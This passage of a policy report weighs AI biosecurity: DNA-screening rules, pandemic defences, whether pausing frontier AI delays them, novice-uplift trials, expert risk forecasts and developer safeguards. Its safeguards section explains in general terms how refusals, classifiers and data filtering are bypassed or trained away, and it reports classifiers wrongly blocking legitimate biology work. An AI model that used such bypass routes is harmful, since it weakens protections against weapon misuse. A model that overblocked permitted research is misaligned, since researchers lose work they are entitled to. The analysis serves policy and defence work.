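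The main obstacle since then has been the law. A 2024 American framework let suppliers choose their own screening software, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. It was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on an official list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

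On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders, and use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

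The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes other specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Esvelt expects the policy to make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that it applies only in the United States and leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use.

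Congress could extend screening requirements to private buyers. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would order the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. The bill would apply to every supplier with American customers, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. It would also introduce regular audits and fines of up to $750,000 for organisations, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A related House bill went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *To improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which starts in January 2027.

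Support for such a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, security specialists and leaders of DNA companies among the other signatories. Semafor reported that the chief executives warned that AI systems outperform PhD virologists on many biotechnology questions. The law would cost AI companies almost nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of which limits on AI they would accept. The DNA companies' support is more significant, because they would have to do the screening. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that many leading firms already meet the bill's standards, so a law would mainly burden competitors that save money by not screening.

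Other countries are moving in the same direction. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding requirements in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to keep American customers.

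In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90 per cent of the suppliers that screen passed the test, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would be reliable. An attacker could look for one of the others, so Monrad and colleagues also want to make it hard to find out which suppliers might let an order through.

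None of this legal work requires better AI, but the screening software has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 *Science* published a study, led by Microsoft researchers, in which AI design tools produced altered versions of dangerous proteins. Some of the altered sequences could get past the software that DNA suppliers use, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. Screening companies repaired their programs before the study appeared. The researchers tested the sequences only on computers and did not show that the altered proteins would be dangerous.

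Specialists closed the gap by improving their own software, without waiting for a more capable general model. A purpose-built algorithm from Ben-Gurion University in Israel has since addressed another weakness. According to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, it distinguished all the harmless sequences in the study's test data from the disguised ones, with no false alarms.

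CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of known dangers will be inadequate once people can easily design new organisms, which it describes as well beyond current AI but perhaps closer than it seems. To recognise a danger that resembles nothing in nature, screeners will probably need models that predict what a genetic sequence does, and those models would have to improve as design tools do.

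### Respirators and cleaner air

A respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters out airborne particles, works in much the same way against an unidentified virus as against a known one. Ventilation and air filters remove germs from a room, and the ultraviolet lamps in Esvelt's plan destroy them.

Such equipment can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and that respirators and cleaner air together prevent 70 per cent of infections. Each infected person then infects 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak shrinks. If the same measures prevented only 50 per cent, each would infect 1.5 others and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly.

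Money and manufacturing are the main constraints on respirators. Hospitals in many countries ran short of masks in 2020, but few buyers will pay to keep spare factories open between pandemics. Masks also have to be stored, replaced when they get old and checked for fit. Building owners pay for air cleaning, but much of the benefit goes to people whom their visitors would otherwise have infected. Building regulations could correct this. The ultraviolet lamps also need more testing in ordinary buildings, partly because they produce some ozone.

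A pause in AI development would barely affect defences such as filters and germicidal lamps, because governments could protect people with equipment they can already buy. A more capable AI might still find a better filter material or a cheaper lamp.

### Finding an outbreak early

Esvelt proposes routine sequencing, for which laboratories can take samples from sewage or patients. Software compares the sequences with those of known organisms and looks for any that are becoming more common from week to week.

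Early warning is valuable because infections multiply. If their number doubles every three days, an outbreak detected a week earlier is about a fifth of the size. That difference might determine whether health workers can still trace and isolate the people infected.

Specialised AI can improve the analysis. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection (Homeland Security News Wire, *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*). AI can also help investigators identify who carried out a secret attack, according to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026).

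No model can detect a pathogen in samples that nobody has taken. If a city collects sewage once a week and needs four days to deliver and sequence it, cutting the analysis time from a day to an hour saves less than one day. Collecting samples daily would usually save more. Officials also need the money and legal authority to respond to an uncertain warning. These obstacles matter more than the AI's ability, at least until far more places collect samples.

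### Vaccines and drugs

Designing Moderna's Covid vaccine took 2 of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the vaccine's authorisation in the United States. Chinese scientists published the genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and American government researchers settled the design on 13 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

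If a better AI had made everything before the first dose ten times faster, the first 65 days would have shrunk to about a week, and the vaccine would have arrived about 58 days sooner. That could save a great many lives in a pandemic, but the remaining 277 days of trials, manufacturing and review would not have changed. Researchers would still have had to wait to see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often than others.

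The vaccine took only two days to design partly because scientists had studied related viruses for years and already knew which protein it should use. Design might take far longer for an unfamiliar pathogen, so AI could save more time there. AI might also shorten trials by selecting candidates that are less likely to fail.

Specialised design tools have already contributed to an approved vaccine. In June 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine based on a protein particle that researchers at the University of Washington had designed on a computer. It came a year and a half after the first Covid vaccines, so computational design alone did not make development fast. Researchers at the same university have since used RFdiffusion, a protein-design model, to create small antibodies that attach to an influenza protein.

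General models are starting to do similar work. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed protein binders for 14 targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A binder attaches to a chosen molecule, much as an antibody does, and can be an early step towards a drug, but it still has to pass safety tests and trials.

Some evidence also suggests that general models can make laboratory work cheaper. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of ingredients for a gram of a test protein fell from $698 to $422, about 40 per cent. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The result suggests that better general models could speed up drug development. But GPT-5 is already available,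 so pausing the training of its successors would not remove the help it gives.

Governments can also develop vaccines and test their safety before an outbreak, for example by preparing prototypes for the main families of viruses. A manufacturer would then only have to adapt a prototype to the new threat. This work requires steady funding, but in August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

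### The plans for defence and the money behind them

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group at the Atlantic Council, makes the case for treating AI as a national priority in biodefence. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds AI as the sixteenth item on the Commission's list of technologies that could end pandemics. The Commission calls for investment in AI that spots unusual disease patterns, finds promising drugs and vaccines, screens DNA orders, and traces an attack to its source. It also wants secure facilities for testing the most dangerous abilities of AI models.

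The Commission thinks AI can also strengthen its other fifteen priorities, but it mostly describes what AI could do rather than measuring how much it has helped. It cites OpenAI's product announcements to support its claim that biological models are faster and cheaper than older methods. It also overstates the 2025 screening study by writing that each redesigned protein kept its function, which the researchers had not shown in a laboratory.

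Most of the Commission's requests are about using AI and do not require faster development of frontier models. The Commission wants government departments to have access to advanced commercial models, and it wants the necessary data, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. Governments could start on all of this with existing models. A pause would interfere with the plan mainly if it stopped defenders from using those models.

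RAND published a broader strategy in August 2026, aimed at events at least ten times as deadly as Covid. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says in a RAND podcast (2026) that the strategy combines nine measures because no single one is reliable enough. Axios sums them up as managing access to dangerous information, making materials harder to get, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers.

Four independent safeguards that each stop half of all attempts would let through one attempt in sixteen, while three would let through one in eight. A government that lacks one AI-based safeguard may face twice the risk, but strengthening a different safeguard could make up for it. Combining safeguards helps less if the same method defeats several of them.

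RAND counts preparation for outbreaks as a form of deterrence, since an attacker has less reason to use a weapon that will probably fail. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* takes a similar approach. Such deterrence should work better against states than against Esvelt's zealots, but even a zealot might give up on a method that seems unlikely to kill many people.

Early warning, medical treatments and deterrence depend less on new inventions than on organisation. CGSR concludes that the technologies for a strong biological defence are "now largely available" but that nobody has combined them into a working system. According to an essay republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), every American administration since 1996 has published a plan against biological threats. Congress has never fully funded one, and no administration has fully carried one out.

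### What a pause would delay

The table covers a one-year pause in training more capable general models, during which defenders keep the models they have. Its last column is a judgement based on the obstacles described above, since nobody has measured the effect directly.

| Defence | Main obstacles | AI it needs | Probable effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Gaps in the law; NIST's funding | Ordinary software, plus specialised models for AI-designed sequences | None on the rules, little on the software |
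| Respirators | Money, manufacturing and fit | None | None |
| Cleaner indoor air | Cost, building rules and tests of new lamps | None | None |
| Early detection by sequencing | Too few samples; money and authority to act | Ordinary software; specialised models help | Slightly slower improvement in analysis |
| Vaccines and drugs | Trials, factories and funding | Specialised models help with design; general models may speed up research | Up to about two months' delay for a familiar kind of virus, perhaps longer for an unfamiliar one |

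The estimate for vaccines generously assumes that the delayed model would have made the work before trials ten times faster. The delay would also matter only if an outbreak began while the model was unavailable. If the chance of an outbreak is 2 per cent a year, a loss of 58 days per outbreak averages just over one day for each year of pause.

Ordinary government delays can last longer than a one-year pause in AI development. NTI says the White House issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. A lack of AI did not cause that delay. During a one-year pause, a government could gain more for pandemic defence by meeting such deadlines than it would lose by waiting for a better model.

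The estimate could be too low if future models make discoveries that current ones cannot. A future model might design a vaccine that protects against a whole family of viruses, or a drug that works against most of them. If only a more capable general model could do this, a year's pause might delay the discovery by a year, and many people could die in the meantime. The evidence from 2026 does not show that such discoveries depend on more capable general models, but it does not rule it out. The case for a trade-off would be much stronger if frontier models began to shorten trials and manufacturing as well as design.

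### Exempting biological models

A government that paused frontier training could still let developers improve specialised biological models. It might not need an explicit exemption, because most of these models use far less computing power than frontier models and would not be covered by a limit on only the largest training runs.

This would remove most of the remaining conflict between a pause and pandemic defence. Researchers could keep improving tools for screening DNA, analysing samples and designing vaccines. It would also barely weaken a pause meant to prevent loss of control, since a model that only predicts protein shapes does not make plans or carry them out. Defenders would still have to wait for general models that are better at running experiments and interpreting the results.

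The exemption would need a clear boundary. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites GPT-Rosalind among its evidence for models built for biology, but OpenAI, which made it, is best known for general models. A developer could add biological data to a frontier training run and call the result a biology model. To prevent this, a regulator could cap the computing power of exempt models and exclude any that can also write software or act independently on a computer.

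A more serious objection is that biological models can help attackers as well as defenders. In August 2026 *Science* published work by researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute who used AI to design 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments, but Hindustan Times points out that AI can now contribute to the design of complete viruses. AI design tools also produced the altered proteins in the 2025 screening study. A 2025 RAND report, summarised in the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, also concluded that biology currently favours attackers. If so, improving the same tools for everyone could increase the danger even while helping vaccine designers.

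American rules have sometimes treated these models as the more dangerous kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The White House's July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research is more lenient. It bans several kinds of experiment but generally permits work done entirely on a computer (Wain-Hobson, 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

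Restricting access may be better than halting the models' development. Guerra is especially worried about biological tools and data that anyone can download. She told Axios that governments should fund large projects to gather data for curing diseases, but let only legitimate scientists use the data that would be most useful for making a weapon. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends filtering the requests people make to biological design tools and the tools' outputs. Both measures would allow vetted vaccine researchers to continue their work, though they might slow other scientists down, and neither would affect copies that people have already downloaded.

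The exemption therefore makes more sense for a pause meant to prevent loss of control than for one meant to prevent pandemics. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic has good reason to restrict the most dangerous biological models whether or not frontier training stops.

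## How much AI adds to biological risk, and how far safeguards reduce it

The case for restricting or delaying an AI model to prevent a pandemic depends on how much the model would help an attacker, which researchers call uplift. They have mostly measured uplift for general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and mostly with novices. Their results vary widely, partly because some studies had participants work in a laboratory and others had them work at a computer.

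### Novices in a laboratory

Much of the concern dates from April 2025, when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions describe a failed experiment and ask for the most likely cause. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. However, a novice may be unable to describe what went wrong or carry out the remedy. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published reflections by a researcher who had helped test whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise could not.

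*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that test, the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

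The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The models did seem to help with some of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling of it. The researchers chose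 this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had specified in advance.

The trial was also less sensitive than planned. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

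Hong and colleagues used mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Their results are only limited direct evidence about the models of late 2026. The 2025 models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and, according to Homeland Security Newswire, also found frequent wrong advice. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Hands-on skill is hard to teach in writing, but a more accurate model would make fewer of these mistakes, so part of what held novices back in 2025 may disappear as general models improve.

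### Problems solved on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger effects when the work needed no laboratory. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets experts attempted, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was fairly small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 people with a scientific background did the programming tasks, usually one task each.

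The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, assisted novices averaged 28 per cent, while the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). People could therefore get more help from existing models by learning to use them better, and a pause in training would not prevent that.

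*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI gives real uplift, but mainly in digital work. It warns against directly comparing figures from different kinds of study. An early OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants and a RAND exercise both found no statistically significant advantage from language models in planning an attack. Zhang and colleagues' result may differ because their study used better models, tasks that were easier to score, or a different choice of participants.

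The most recent trial is even harder to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, Beam's developer, gave novices five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a past pandemic virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives a novice material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one participant's result was an outlier. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either helps beyond what novices could find on the internet. But it is the right comparison for deciding whether releasing Beam would increase the risk, because an attacker could already use Kimi K3. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

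The laboratory trial tested only novices, so it does not show what AI could do for an attacker with scientific training. Half of the people in OpenAI's early evaluation were specialists with doctorates, but it tested GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, and involved no laboratory work. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. AI would mostly help specialists work faster and solve problems more easily. Because specialists start much closer to success, small gains for them could matter more than large gains for novices.

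### Developers' assessments and signs of misuse

Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for models that could help expert teams make new ones far deadlier than Covid. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document that accompanies the models, Anthropic judged that they had not crossed CB-2. But it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic, which sells the model, uses its own judgement to decide whether that kind of help reaches CB-2.

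Outsiders cannot easily test how much AI adds to biological risk. Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times, in a September 2026 report carried by the Irish Times, that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean having someone build a biological weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that detecting a jump in biological ability usually takes slow and expensive laboratory work, whereas a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect. Developers therefore add protections when they can no longer rule out the danger, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did in 2025. These precautions are sensible, but they do not prove that a model gives dangerous uplift.

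There is also some evidence that people are seeking such help. An October 2026 essay in War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases show that monitoring catches some worrying requests, but not how many it misses. The users may not have wanted to hurt anyone, since a scientist might hide their location just to use a service that is unavailable in their country.

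Hardly anyone with the skill to carry out a biological attack wants to do so. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. AI would increase the danger mainly by helping people who already have the motive. Researchers know very little about how many such people there are, so they could not predict the number of attacks even if they accurately measured how much AI helps an attacker.

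### General models and specialised tools

Writing in War on the Rocks, a researcher who works on bioengineering and the spread of viruses between species doubts that slowing frontier models would do much against biological threats. The researcher considers specialised tools for designing proteins and genomes more important, and these can be built with a fraction of the resources that a frontier model needs. In 2022, the best tools for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target produced about one working design in a thousand. By 2025, about half of the best tools' designs worked, so a small team can now make progress that once required far more laboratory work.

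In the August study of AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, only about 5 per cent of the designs were viable. Those that were viable were all at least 92 per cent identical to a known virus, and turning the designs into viruses took considerable manual work. The essayist thinks these limits make the near-term danger similar to that from known viruses, so ordinary pandemic defences are the best protection.

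But general models may determine who can use the specialised tools. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, tried AlphaFold's database and was soon confused. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects people to use AI agents that will run the tools and explain the results. Chan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that enabled a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. If agents become reliable at such work, slowing general models would delay less skilled people's access to design tools, but would do little to hold back laboratories whose staff already know how to use them.

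### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Nobody can run an experiment that would settle how much AI adds to the risk, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with good records in other fields. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, under various assumptions about AI. The table gives the experts' median answers. Its last column adds a simple calculation of the ten-year risk if the yearly figure stayed the same.

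| Assumption | Median yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The last row is for a scenario where frontier models have closed weights and better protection against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Going by the medians, these safeguards together remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds.

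Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute found that o3 had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecast were right, the yearly risk would have been about 1.5 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not draw this conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of the laboratory trial came out. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. The two surveys used different people and wording, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, the first group seems to have overestimated how well a written test indicates real danger.

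The 77 forecasters also overestimated the models. Their median prediction was that 27 per cent of the people using language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. The virologists among them were the least accurate, predicting 40 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. This group's median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their median estimate was 0.7 per cent for a scenario in which a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold uplift.

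The answers behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half ranged from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. The definition included laboratory accidents, so only part of the estimated risk comes from misuse.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report higher figures for a much broader category. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks under two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carried on as before and one in which they adopted pragmatic mitigations. In both scenarios, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years was above 10 per cent.

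This estimate covers malicious software and autonomous weapons as well as biology, so it is not an estimate of pandemic risk alone. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. The absolute numbers are also open to doubt. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least a 70 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the survey is still more useful for ranking dangers than for measuring them. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

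### What the estimates say about slowing down

Neither survey covered a slowdown in AI development, but we can roughly estimate its effect from the 2025 figures. Suppose a slowdown meant it took AI a year longer to enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Without safeguards, that delay would avoid 0.95 percentage points of risk, the difference between 1.25 and 0.3 per cent. With safeguards, it would avoid only 0.1 points. On these numbers, slowing AI reduces the risk of misuse almost ten times as much if governments and companies have failed to put the safeguards in place.

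The calculation assumes that the safeguards work as well as the experts supposed. It also assumes that when experts forecast a higher risk if AI has a certain ability, the ability causes the whole increase. But a forecaster asked to suppose that AI has mastered virology by 2026 may conclude that AI in general is advancing faster than expected, and raise the estimate partly for that reason. Delaying this one ability would then avoid less risk than the difference between the forecasts suggests.

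A pause would affect only models better than today's, and the uplift trials don't measure the risk those models would add. Hong and colleagues compared having access to a 2025 model with having none. They found a small effect, but the next generation of models could still be dangerous. Even a large effect would not have shown that a pause could help. A more relevant experiment would compare novices and trained biologists using today's public models with similar groups using an unreleased one.

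These percentages also can't be used as the background risk h in the calculations about how long to delay superintelligence, because an epidemic that just met the survey's threshold would kill about one person in 80,000, which is far from ending humanity's prospects.

### How the safeguards work

Developers have several ways to keep a model from helping with biological weapons. Most depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. The table describes the burdens of these safeguards in general terms because they vary with the product and the kind of research.

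| Safeguard | How it works | If anyone can download the model | Cost to legitimate researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer leaves out dangerous material, so the model learns less about it | Still has some effect, but further training can restore the missing knowledge | The model knows less about the organisms they study |
| Refusals | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Users can train the refusals away | The model declines some harmless questions |
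| Classifiers | Separate software checks requests and answers, and blocks some of them | Users need not run the software | The software blocks some legitimate work |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity | The developer cannot see what users do | Less privacy for confidential projects |
| Trusted access | The developer checks who users are before giving them the full abilities | There is no access left to control | Paperwork, delay and perhaps exclusion |

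A downloaded model keeps the effects of data filtering and of training to refuse harmful requests, but neither is permanent. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest ability with these viruses by training the model further, and conclude that filtering alone is not enough.

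The problem is especially serious for specialised tools. One survey found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Among the leading tools examined closely and considered potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. The forecast that safeguards could reduce the yearly risk to 0.4 per cent assumed closed weights for frontier models, so it is much less reassuring if open-weight models reach the same abilities soon afterwards.

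Safeguards on closed models are not secure either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both harmful and legitimate uses, despite the models' safeguards. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (April 2026) describes New York Times interviews with specialists who advise AI companies on product safety. Several chatbots had given them detailed, alarming answers, and one expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

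The companies may be right about those particular answers, because a specialist can use information that would not help a novice much. But their reply claims only that uplift is low, and does not defend the safeguards. No laboratory trial has compared novices using a model with safeguards to novices using the same model without them. Hong and colleagues switched off the classifiers for every participant who had a language model, so their trial cannot show how much difference classifiers make.

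### What safeguards cost researchers

Vaccine designers and weapon-makers need much of the same information, as Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times. A classifier strict enough to stop most attackers will therefore also stop some people working on defence. Nobody appears to have published a reliable rate of wrongly blocked requests in biology, but it could be high.

Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others will stop 95 malicious requests and nearly 10,000 legitimate ones. The wrongly blocked requests will be spread unevenly across biology. Somebody studying how a virus escapes immunity, work that is essential for designing vaccines, may be blocked every day, while a botanist may never notice the classifier.

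Developers can make safeguards less of a hindrance to researchers by offering a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic's Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer in those fields. Researchers still get help from this less capable model, but so do attackers, to the extent that its own safeguards allow.

Trusted access is a more complete remedy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such programmes. Amodei suggests building on the procedures of pharmaceutical companies, whose staff already handle dangerous material. That would suit large firms better than small university laboratories or public-health institutes in poor countries, which may be less able to meet a developer's requirements. Vetting also gives little protection against an approved scientist who turns to crime. Chan and colleagues regard such insiders as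 a distinct risk because they can get past many of the checks that stop outsiders.

A public institution could do some of the vetting. In November 2026 Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported on Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up medical research with AI and to prevent AI's use for weapons. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. Google DeepMind is considering trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models. If the lab can extend such access to smaller research groups, they will not each need the resources to pass several companies' vetting.

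This conflict between safeguards and defensive research would exist even if nobody slowed AI. A developer could train new models as fast as possible and still deny them to vaccine researchers. It could also stop training and give every vetted researcher full use of its best existing model. Better vetting or a more accurate classifier can restore researchers' access in the first case, but neither can provide the models that a pause in training delays.

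If safeguards keep most biologists from using the newest model for their work, delaying its successor would hold them back less than a comparison of the models' abilities would suggest. And if developers used a pause to build more accurate classifiers and better vetting, researchers might get more help during the pause than they had before it.

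## What cyber defence shows about giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a model that it considered too dangerous to release publicly. It wanted them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. This is close to what Toner proposes for the adaptation buffer, and is the best test so far of what defenders can do with early access.

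### Who got Mythos Preview first

The model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's launch statement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that protect open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

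The model had already found some very old flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Starting with large software makers was sensible, because one repair to a browser protects everyone who installs the update. But it meant many operators of essential services had to wait. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, some in power, water and health care. It also said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. From October, regional hospitals and town utilities could apply for a version with reduced safeguards, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating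 Is Still the Hard Part*.

### What the model could do in simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

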